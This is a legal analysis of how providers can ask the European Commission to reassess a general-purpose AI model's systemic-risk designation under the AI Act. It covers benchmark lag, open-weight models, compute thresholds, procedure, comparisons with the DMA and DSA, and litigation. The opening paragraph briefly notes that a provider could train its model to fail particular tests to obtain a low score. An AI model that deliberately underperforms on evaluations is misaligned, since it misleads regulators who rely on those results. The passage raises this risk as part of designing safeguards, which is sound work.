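The AI Office will want to check the results, because the provider benefits from a low score. A company could give its model too few attempts, or train it to fail particular tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect the risk to the company's reputation to discourage this, but that deterrent is weaker when results are filed confidentially. A more useful safeguard here is their rule that the regulator's result prevails if the regulator gets substantially better performance with the methods the provider says it used. They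 also suggest choosing tests that require no more than about $1,000 and three days of one skilled person's time, which makes checking realistic. Long autonomous tasks will often exceed these limits, and for those they recommend running a representative subset.

### Where a lag isn't enough

The open-weight model from the first example already scored below the leaders when the Commission designated it, and tens of thousands of European businesses built on it. By 2028 it may be two years behind. If the designation rested on impact alone, the lag changes almost nothing, because the Commission never claimed that the model was at the frontier. If the decision also cited capability, the lag weakens that part but not the rest. The provider could still argue that a weak model can't present systemic risks under Article 3(65), but it could have argued this on the day of the designation, so the argument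 is not new. Risk could even increase as the model falls behind, if businesses keep an outdated and error-prone model in important products because replacing it is expensive.

It is also unclear which version of an open-weight model to test, because nobody can recall released copies. The provider may have left its model unchanged since 2027 while other developers have trained it further and connected it to better tools. A version modified by another company may legally be a different model, but Annex XIII lists adaptability to new tasks among its criteria, so the Commission could treat these improvements as evidence of what the original allows people to do. A provider should therefore test its model with the best publicly available tools and address well-known modified versions, rather than rely only on scores from the day of release.

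The cautious approach would be to keep an open-weight model designated for longer, because the provider can't withdraw it. But the provider can't add safeguards to downloaded copies either, so the designation achieves less than it would for a hosted model. It mostly preserves the duties to evaluate the model and report incidents. The Act treats open-weight and hosted models alike, and being far behind the frontier should count for an open-weight model if the copies in circulation are far behind too.

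**Regular updates.** A provider's updates remain part of the same model, so the lag is how far the *latest* version is behind the frontier. A provider that improves its model every few months may never have a lag to report, even if the version that the Commission designated is long obsolete. Better tools can also reduce the lag. The agents in the Remote Labor Index are models with tools, and a new way of planning work or checking results could raise a score without further training. The provider should disclose such changes and test the model in the form that customers use.

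A planned update makes the request harder to assess. Suppose the provider shows that its model is 17 months behind the frontier, but intends to release a version in August that will catch up. The lag is real on the day of the request, but the Commission could reasonably wait until August to decide. If it lifts the designation before then, nothing prevents it from designating the model again.

A model can be mediocre overall and excellent at virology, perhaps because its provider trained it on unusually good biological data. The combined score above would hardly reveal this, since none of its four tests is specifically about dangerous biology. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that a method of this kind is only as general as the tests in it, and they say they wouldn't use programming tests to assess biological capabilities.

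The definition of high-impact capabilities doesn't require a model to match the leaders at everything. The Commission could therefore maintain the designation because the model still equals the best ones in one field that matters for public security. Under Recital 111, benchmarks should be strong predictors of both generality and systemic risk. The provider might object that a specialised test doesn't predict generality, but it may predict systemic risk better than a general test. A provider whose designation mentions biology, hacking or another specific danger needs separate evidence for each, preferably from independent experts who have tried to get the best performance out of the model.

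### If the Commission raises the compute threshold

Under Article 51(3), as the European Commission reproduces it, the Commission can amend the compute threshold when necessary for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art". If the Commission raised it from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, it would officially confirm that the frontier had moved. A designated provider could cite the amendment as an objective, dated fact. The provider could also use it to answer the objection from recital 111, because the models above the threshold would then be more capable as a group.

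But a higher threshold isn't evidence about any particular model. The Commission designated the model in the example when its compute was already below the old threshold, so it must have judged the model equivalent for some other reason, perhaps its tools, its users or its unusually good training data. Raising the compute threshold doesn't change any of these.

The Commission's reason for raising the threshold would matter too. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 partly because the present threshold captures models of an earlier generation that likely pose no systemic risk. A provider could use that reasoning if the Commission adopted it. But they also want to keep the number of models manageable for the regulator, and suggest concentrating on the 10 to 20 most advanced. If the Commission raised the threshold because the AI Office was short of staff, the change would be weak evidence that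 anything had become safer. A provider should therefore read the Commission's explanation before relying on the new threshold.

Technical progress can push the threshold up or down. As Erben and colleagues explain, growing resilience and limited staff are reasons to raise it, while more efficient training is a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same capabilities with less compute. Lowering the threshold for that reason wouldn't mean that a lagging model had become more capable. A model might also fall far behind while the threshold stayed the same, either because efficiency had offset the growth in compute or because the Commission hadn't reviewed the threshold.

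A higher threshold could also make the Commission more willing to designate models individually. Erben and colleagues think the threshold doesn't have to be perfect, partly because the Commission has this option. With a threshold of 10^26, a new model at 6 × 10^25 would no longer get systemic-risk status through the presumption, but the Commission might designate it if it seemed dangerous. The provider of an older, weaker model that still had systemic-risk status could then ask why the Commission treated the two alike.

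Article 51(3) also allows the Commission to supplement the benchmarks and indicators for high-impact capabilities. For a provider in this position, that would be more useful than a new compute threshold. If the Commission published tests and a minimum score, and updated both regularly, the provider could measure how far its model fell short of the Commission's standard. Its request would then only need to explain why the remaining grounds for designation, such as reach or a dangerous speciality, no longer applied.

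## What the Commission must do with a request

Under Article 52(5), the Commission "shall take the request into account" and "may decide to reassess" the model. A provider that files in time and gives proper reasons can therefore insist that the Commission consider its request but, on the wording alone, not that it reassess the model.

To take a request into account, the AI Office has to read it, check that the reasons are objective, detailed and new, and judge whether they could change the outcome. A reassessment is much more work because it repeats the overall assessment under Annex XIII. It could take many months, particularly if the AI Office tests the model itself.

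Article 52(5) does not mention a hearing, access to the file, a duty to give reasons or a deadline. These guarantees have to come from general EU law, which binds the Commission even when a regulation does not repeat it. No publicly known request has gone through the procedure, so the steps below are reconstructed from the Act, the guidelines and general EU law.

### From filing to decision

The provider files its request through EU SEND. The European Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026 probably doesn't govern reassessment requests, because its Article 1 limits it to evaluations and fines. Article 14 of the regulation requires digital documents to have a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats like a handwritten one. The Commission counts a document as received on the day it sends an acknowledgement, and as not received if the file won't open, contains malware or has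 a signature that the Commission can't verify. Following these rules anyway takes little effort, and the acknowledgement proves when the Commission got the request, which matters if it never replies.

The Commission must then examine the request. Article 41 of the Charter gives everyone the right to have EU institutions handle their affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a dispute about customs duty on an electron microscope, the Court of Justice held that an authority with discretion over technical questions must examine all relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons. The Court considered these guarantees especially important where an authority has wide discretion.

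The AI Office therefore has to consider every reason in a reassessment request that could change the outcome. It doesn't have to test the model at this stage or answer each argument separately. The officials who prepared the designation may well examine the request too. EU law allows an authority to review its own decisions, but a provider could complain if, for instance, an official had already said that the model would stay designated whatever the evidence.

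The Commission then chooses whether to open a reassessment. If it refuses, it has to tell the provider why, because Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires reasons for legal acts and Article 41 of the Charter requires them for administrative decisions. It probably doesn't have to hold a separate hearing first, since the request already gives the provider a chance to make its case. But if the AI Office wants to refuse because of something the provider hasn't seen, such as an outside evaluation with higher scores, it should show the provider that material and let it respond. (The last two points are inferences from the right to be heard.)

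### Can the AI Office test the model?

If the Commission opens a reassessment, it can get much of the evidence it needs through ordinary correspondence, because a provider that wants to lose its designation has an incentive to answer questions. The AI Office also has staff for technical work. Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation.

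The Commission's compulsory powers are less clear. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office, after consulting the Board, which represents the member states, may evaluate a model on either of two grounds. Under point (a), if the information it has requested isn't enough, the Office may check whether the provider complies with the Act. Under point (b), it may investigate "systemic risks at Union level of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

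Point (a) doesn't fit a reassessment, because a provider can comply fully and still have a designated model. Point (b) probably does, because a designated model remains a model with systemic risk until the Commission decides otherwise, and asking whether it still presents such risks means investigating them. The Commission would use the same test of whether a model can help someone grow a virus whether it was investigating a known risk or reviewing the model's classification, which weakens the objection that point (b) covers only known risks. Point (b) is less useful for a dispute about user numbers, which no evaluation of the model would settle.

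Under this reading, point (b) usually doesn't cover a model below the compute threshold before designation, because it isn't yet a model "with systemic risk". Oddly, the AI Office may therefore have wider testing powers when it reassesses a model than it had when it designated it.

An evaluation can be intrusive. The procedural regulation applies here, and it lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off the logs that would record the testing, as far as confidentiality requires. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, objected to switching off logs in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), because logs are part of the security that Article 55 requires. It also wanted direct access to models to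 be a last resort.

The association also opposed letting the Commission appoint evaluators directly from the scientific panel, but the final regulation allows it. The concern is real in a reassessment if the panel's alert led to the designation, because an expert who voted for the alert might judge whether the designation is still justified. Article 3(5) lets the provider submit reasoned observations about an expert's independence, and the provider should do so before testing starts.

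### Hearing, file and reasons

Under paragraph 36 of the European Commission's guidelines, a provider gets a draft of the decision and access to the file before the Commission rejects its rebuttal, and then gets reasons for the rejection. Paragraph 47, on reassessment, mentions none of these.

The silence probably changes nothing, because in paragraph 36 the Commission presents the guarantees as consequences of the Charter and established principles of EU law, which also apply to reassessments. A decision to maintain a designation is adverse enough to entitle the provider to a hearing, although the Commission could reply that it takes nothing away from the provider. The decision prolongs expensive duties on the basis of a fresh examination and starts another six-month wait.

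Article 94 of the Act, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, adds a guarantee by extending Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation to providers of general-purpose models, with the necessary adaptations. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds of a decision, inform the company of its remedies and, except in urgent cases, give it at least 10 working days to comment beforehand. A decision to maintain a designation seems to fall within this rule. It is less clear whether a refusal to open a reassessment does, because Article 18 was written for measures against products, and a refusal doesn't order the provider to do anything.

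Access to the file could be contentious where the provider argues that its model has fallen behind the frontier. The AI Office may have compared the model with unpublished results from competitors, who won't want the provider to see them. In fine proceedings, the procedural regulation allows named outside lawyers and technical experts to inspect unredacted documents without showing them to their client. The Commission is free to use the same method in a reassessment, though it doesn't have to, and doing so would be better than withholding the comparison altogether.

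It is uncertain how long the Commission may take. A "reasonable time" depends on how complex the case is, what is at stake and whether the provider caused delays. Under the 2026 amendments to the Act, when a national authority asks the AI Office to take over certain cases about AI systems, the Office must announce within four months whether it will act, or give its reasons for not acting (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A designated provider has no such deadline, but could cite the four months as a sign of what the legislator considers feasible for a first answer.

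### How far "may" reaches

Suppose the provider of the hosted model from the earlier examples proves that none of the grounds for designation still applies. Its business users have fallen from 14,000 to 6,000, its model now fails most long programming tasks, and independent experts confirm both changes. The Commission says it has no reason to doubt the evidence but refuses to open a reassessment. Is that refusal lawful?

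Read literally, "may" permits it, and there are sensible reasons for giving the Commission a wide choice. The AI Office has a limited number of specialists, and each reassessment takes some of them away from newer models that are likely to be more capable. Caution is another reason. If the Commission keeps a harmless model designated, the provider loses money and can ask again, whereas the harm from lifting a dangerous model's designation too early may be irreversible.

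On the other side, a designation restricts the freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the Charter protects, so it has to be proportionate. A restriction that was proportionate when imposed may no longer be so if its grounds have disappeared. EU courts accept extensive restrictions on business in the public interest, but it is hard to see what public interest remains once the Commission concedes the facts. General case law also supports the provider, since it obliges an authority to reconsider a final decision when substantial new facts arise. A clause written specifically for designated providers should presumably give them at least as much protection as that general rule.

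In competition law, the Court of First Instance held in *Automec v Commission* (1992) that the Commission needn't investigate every complaint about anti-competitive conduct and may set priorities. It must, however, carefully examine the facts and legal points that the complainant raises, and give reasons for a rejection that a court can review. Article 52(5) looks much like this, with its "shall take into account" and "may decide". But a complainant wants the Commission to act against somebody else and can often go to a national court instead, whereas a designated provider wants relief from duties that the Commission itself imposed and that no national court can lift. The Commission's priorities should therefore be a weaker reason for refusing to reassess a designation than for rejecting a complaint.

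### The Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act

Two other EU laws let the Commission designate companies or services and later undo the designation. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses rely on to reach customers. Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 3 - 4)* page gives the wording of Article 4 of the DMA. The Digital Services Act (DSA) has stricter rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

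| | AI Act, Article 52(5) | DMA, Article 4 | DSA, Article 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Commission does | Must consider a request; may reassess | May reconsider, amend or repeal | Must terminate |
| On what ground | New reasons since the designation | A substantial change in the facts, or incomplete, incorrect or misleading information | Too few users for an uninterrupted year |
| Earliest date | Six months after the designation | Any moment | Once the year is over |
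| Review without a request | Not mentioned | At least every three years | Not needed, since termination doesn't depend on a request |

The DSA requires the Commission to end a designation in certain circumstances. The DSA and the DMA both date from 2022, so the drafters of the AI Act could draw on both models, and they chose "may". That choice supports reading Article 52(5) as giving the Commission real discretion. But the duty in the DSA depends on a single number, while the AI Act requires an overall assessment of seven criteria, so the drafters may simply have wanted to avoid an automatic result.

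The comparison with the DMA favours providers somewhat more. Article 4 of the DMA also uses "may", but a gatekeeper whose request fails still gets a review within three years. The AI Act has no periodic review, so a designated provider can make the Commission look at its model again only by sending a request. This is a reason to take the duty to consider that request seriously.

The one completed removal under the DMA, that of Facebook Marketplace, is somewhat encouraging. The Commission designated Marketplace on 5 September 2023, and Meta asked for its removal on 5 March 2024. According to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), Meta argued that it had removed business users and limited the service to sales between consumers. The Commission found that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 yearly active business users in 2024 and ended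 its designation on 23 April 2025.

Meta had caused the change itself. Hirst (2025), in *Meta purged up to 200,000 Marketplace businesses to shed DMA yoke*, reports that the company removed more than 150,000 EU sellers from the platform shortly before its request. The Commission evidently did not object, which suggests that it would also accept a fall in business users that an AI provider had caused deliberately. The DMA's threshold of 10,000 business users is the same as in criterion (f) of Annex XIII, although the DMA counts users active each year and the annex counts registered ones.

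The removal doesn't prove that the Commission had to act, because the Commission agreed with Meta and no court had to rule on a refusal. The removal also took more than 13 months, and a similar delay for an AI model could last for most of the model's commercial life.

Taken together, these points suggest that "may" leaves the Commission a wide choice in doubtful cases and little in clear ones. It can refuse if business users have fallen only from 14,000 to 13,000, or if they have fallen to 6,000 but the programming results still justify the designation. It can also refuse the strong request described above for a specific reason, for example because the provider has announced an update for next month that will restore the lost abilities. A shortage of staff could justify a delay. It shouldn't justify leaving the provider under the duties indefinitely when the Commission accepts that their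 basis has gone. (This is an argument about how a court would probably read the clause; none has done so.)

The Commission's discretion also ends once it has completed a reassessment. If it finds that the model no longer has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in Article 51(1)(a), the model no longer meets the condition for systemic-risk status, and the Commission should have to lift the designation.

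### Going to court

A provider can challenge four things: the designation, a refusal to reassess, a decision to maintain the designation, and silence.

A provider can challenge the designation itself before the General Court under Article 263 TFEU, but the deadline expires before the provider may send its first reassessment request. Meta brought such an action alongside its request about Marketplace, and the General Court annulled the Marketplace designation on 3 June 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Markets Act*, press release, 2026). The Commission had relied on data from the three years before the designation without concretely analysing changes that Meta made on 31 July 2023, five weeks before the decision, when it limited how many listings each user could publish. The court found that the Commission had made an error of law and given insufficient reasons.

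By then Marketplace had been off the list for over a year, and a Commission spokesperson told Agence Europe that the impact was limited (*European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation*, 2026). Meta's request had succeeded much faster than its lawsuit, but removal ended the designation only for the future, while annulment means that, in law, the designation never validly existed.

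The judgment also matters for reassessments. EU courts judge a Commission decision on the facts and law at the time it was made. If a provider reports in September that it has lost half its customers, the Commission can't maintain the designation in December based on figures from March, at least not without explaining why the loss makes no difference.

EU courts don't hear challenges to merely confirmatory acts, so the Commission could also oppose an action against a refusal by arguing that the refusal only repeats the designation.

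If the request contains substantial new facts, the argument that the refusal merely confirms the designation should fail, because the refusal then addresses something the designation didn't. The court may therefore have to assess the quality of the new reasons to decide whether it can hear the case. A provider could also argue that a refusal under Article 52(5) is never merely confirmatory, since the Act gives the provider a right to ask and obliges the Commission to consider the request. That argument is plausible but untested. A decision to maintain the designation after a full reassessment doesn't raise this problem.

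If the Commission doesn't answer, the provider can bring an action for failure to act under Article 265 TFEU. The provider first has to formally call on the Commission to act. The Commission then has two months to define its position, and if it doesn't, the provider has two more months to sue. For example, a provider that sends its request on 1 September 2027, hears nothing and sends the formal call on 1 March 2028 can go to court from the beginning of May.

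The provider could gain little in court. Because the Commission must consider the request, the court could find that it should have answered, but that answer may be a refusal. A refusal in April would also end the failure to act, and the provider would then have to challenge the refusal instead. If the Commission is merely slow, a complaint to the European Ombudsman is cheaper, although the Ombudsman's recommendations aren't binding.

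EU courts review the Commission's technical assessments for manifest error and don't replace its judgement with their own. A provider is therefore unlikely to win by arguing that a 25-point gap on a programming test should have weighed more than the model's strength in virology. But under *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, judges check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion. They also decide questions of law for themselves, such as whether "recorded" refers to today's most advanced models or those at the designation date.

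In the Meta judgment, Meta won on Marketplace because the Commission had made a legal error and left out reasons. It lost on Messenger, where the court agreed with the Commission that Meta's arguments didn't manifestly call the legal presumptions into question. A provider should therefore look first for evidence the Commission ignored or a question it left unanswered.

The court can annul the Commission's refusal, but it can't lift the designation. After an annulment, the Commission has to consider the request again and may refuse it again for better reasons. Either side can appeal the court's judgment to the Court of Justice on points of law.

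### Interim relief

Challenging an EU decision in court does not automatically suspend it. The General Court's president can suspend a designation if the case looks arguable, the provider would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and the balance of interests favours suspension. The second condition, known as urgency, is usually the hardest to meet because EU judges rarely regard financial loss as irreparable. In February 2024 the president refused to suspend the designation of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, under the Digital Markets Act because the company had not shown urgency.

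Interim relief against a refusal to reassess is even less promising. If a judge suspends the refusal, the provider still has a designated model and a pending request. The provider would need an order temporarily releasing it from its duties, and a judge would hesitate to grant that while the model's risks remain in dispute.

### What happens to the duties

The provider's duties continue while a request is pending. Article 52(5) doesn't provide for any suspension, and paragraph 41 of the guidelines rules one out for rebuttals, where the Commission hasn't yet decided anything. A provider with a formal decision against it is unlikely to get better treatment.

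A pending request gives no protection from fines either. Under Article 10 of the procedural regulation, the Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day a continuing breach ends. For example, a provider might stop its adversarial testing in October 2027 because it expects its request to succeed. If the Commission lifts the designation on 1 December 2027, it still has until December 2032 to fine the provider for those two months without testing. Requests for information and certain other steps restart the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding any time when court proceedings suspend the period.

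If a court annulled the designation instead, the Article 55 duties would never have applied, and a fine for breaching them should lose its legal basis. (This is an inference from the retroactive effect of annulment.) A provider with a good case against the original decision therefore has a reason to continue its lawsuit even after a successful reassessment.

When the Commission lifts a designation, the provider's duties under Article 55 end, unless the model has meanwhile crossed the compute threshold. An open-weight provider regains its exemptions from the documentation duties if it still meets their conditions. The ordinary duties of Article 53 remain, and the Commission must update the public list.

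The duties most likely end when the Commission informs the provider, as they do after an accepted rebuttal. Duties under the DSA, by contrast, continue for another four months. The provider probably still has to tell the AI Office about any incident that happened before the notification, because the duty to report it had already arisen.

Article 52(5) doesn't let the Commission lift only some of the obligations that come with systemic-risk status, for example by waiving the evaluations while keeping the incident reports. But in paragraph 24 of the guidelines, the Commission expects risk measures to be proportionate to the systemic risks. If a request fails but the AI Office accepts that the model has become less dangerous, the provider can use that finding to justify lighter testing.

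### Lifting a designation unasked, and designating again

Article 4 of the DMA lets the Commission reopen a designation "upon request or on its own initiative". The 2026 amendments to the AI Act use the same words in the new Article 75b, which covers commitments that operators of AI systems offer during an investigation. Article 52(5) doesn't contain these words, so one could infer that the Commission may reassess a model only after a request.

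The Commission can probably end a designation without a request, because general EU law usually lets it withdraw its own decisions and ending a designation early harms nobody's rights. Article 52(6) also requires it to keep the list of systemic-risk models up to date, which would be difficult if it could not remove a model whose provider had gone bankrupt and left nobody to make a request. However, nothing in the Act requires the Commission to check old designations.

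After withdrawing a designation, the Commission can designate the same model again. Article 52(4) sets no waiting period and no limit on how often the Commission may use the power. It does need a reason, since a new designation on unchanged facts would contradict its recent finding and upset the expectations of a provider that had relied on that finding. A large update, a surge in users or the discovery that the provider had submitted misleading test results would be enough.

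The Commission may want to hear of such changes early, and could try to attach the renotification condition it uses for accepted rebuttals when it lifts a designation. Article 52(5) does not expressly provide for this, so a provider could contest the condition, but it would gain little by doing so. A second designation would give the provider a new right to a hearing and a new deadline for going to court, and the provider would have to wait another six months before its next request.
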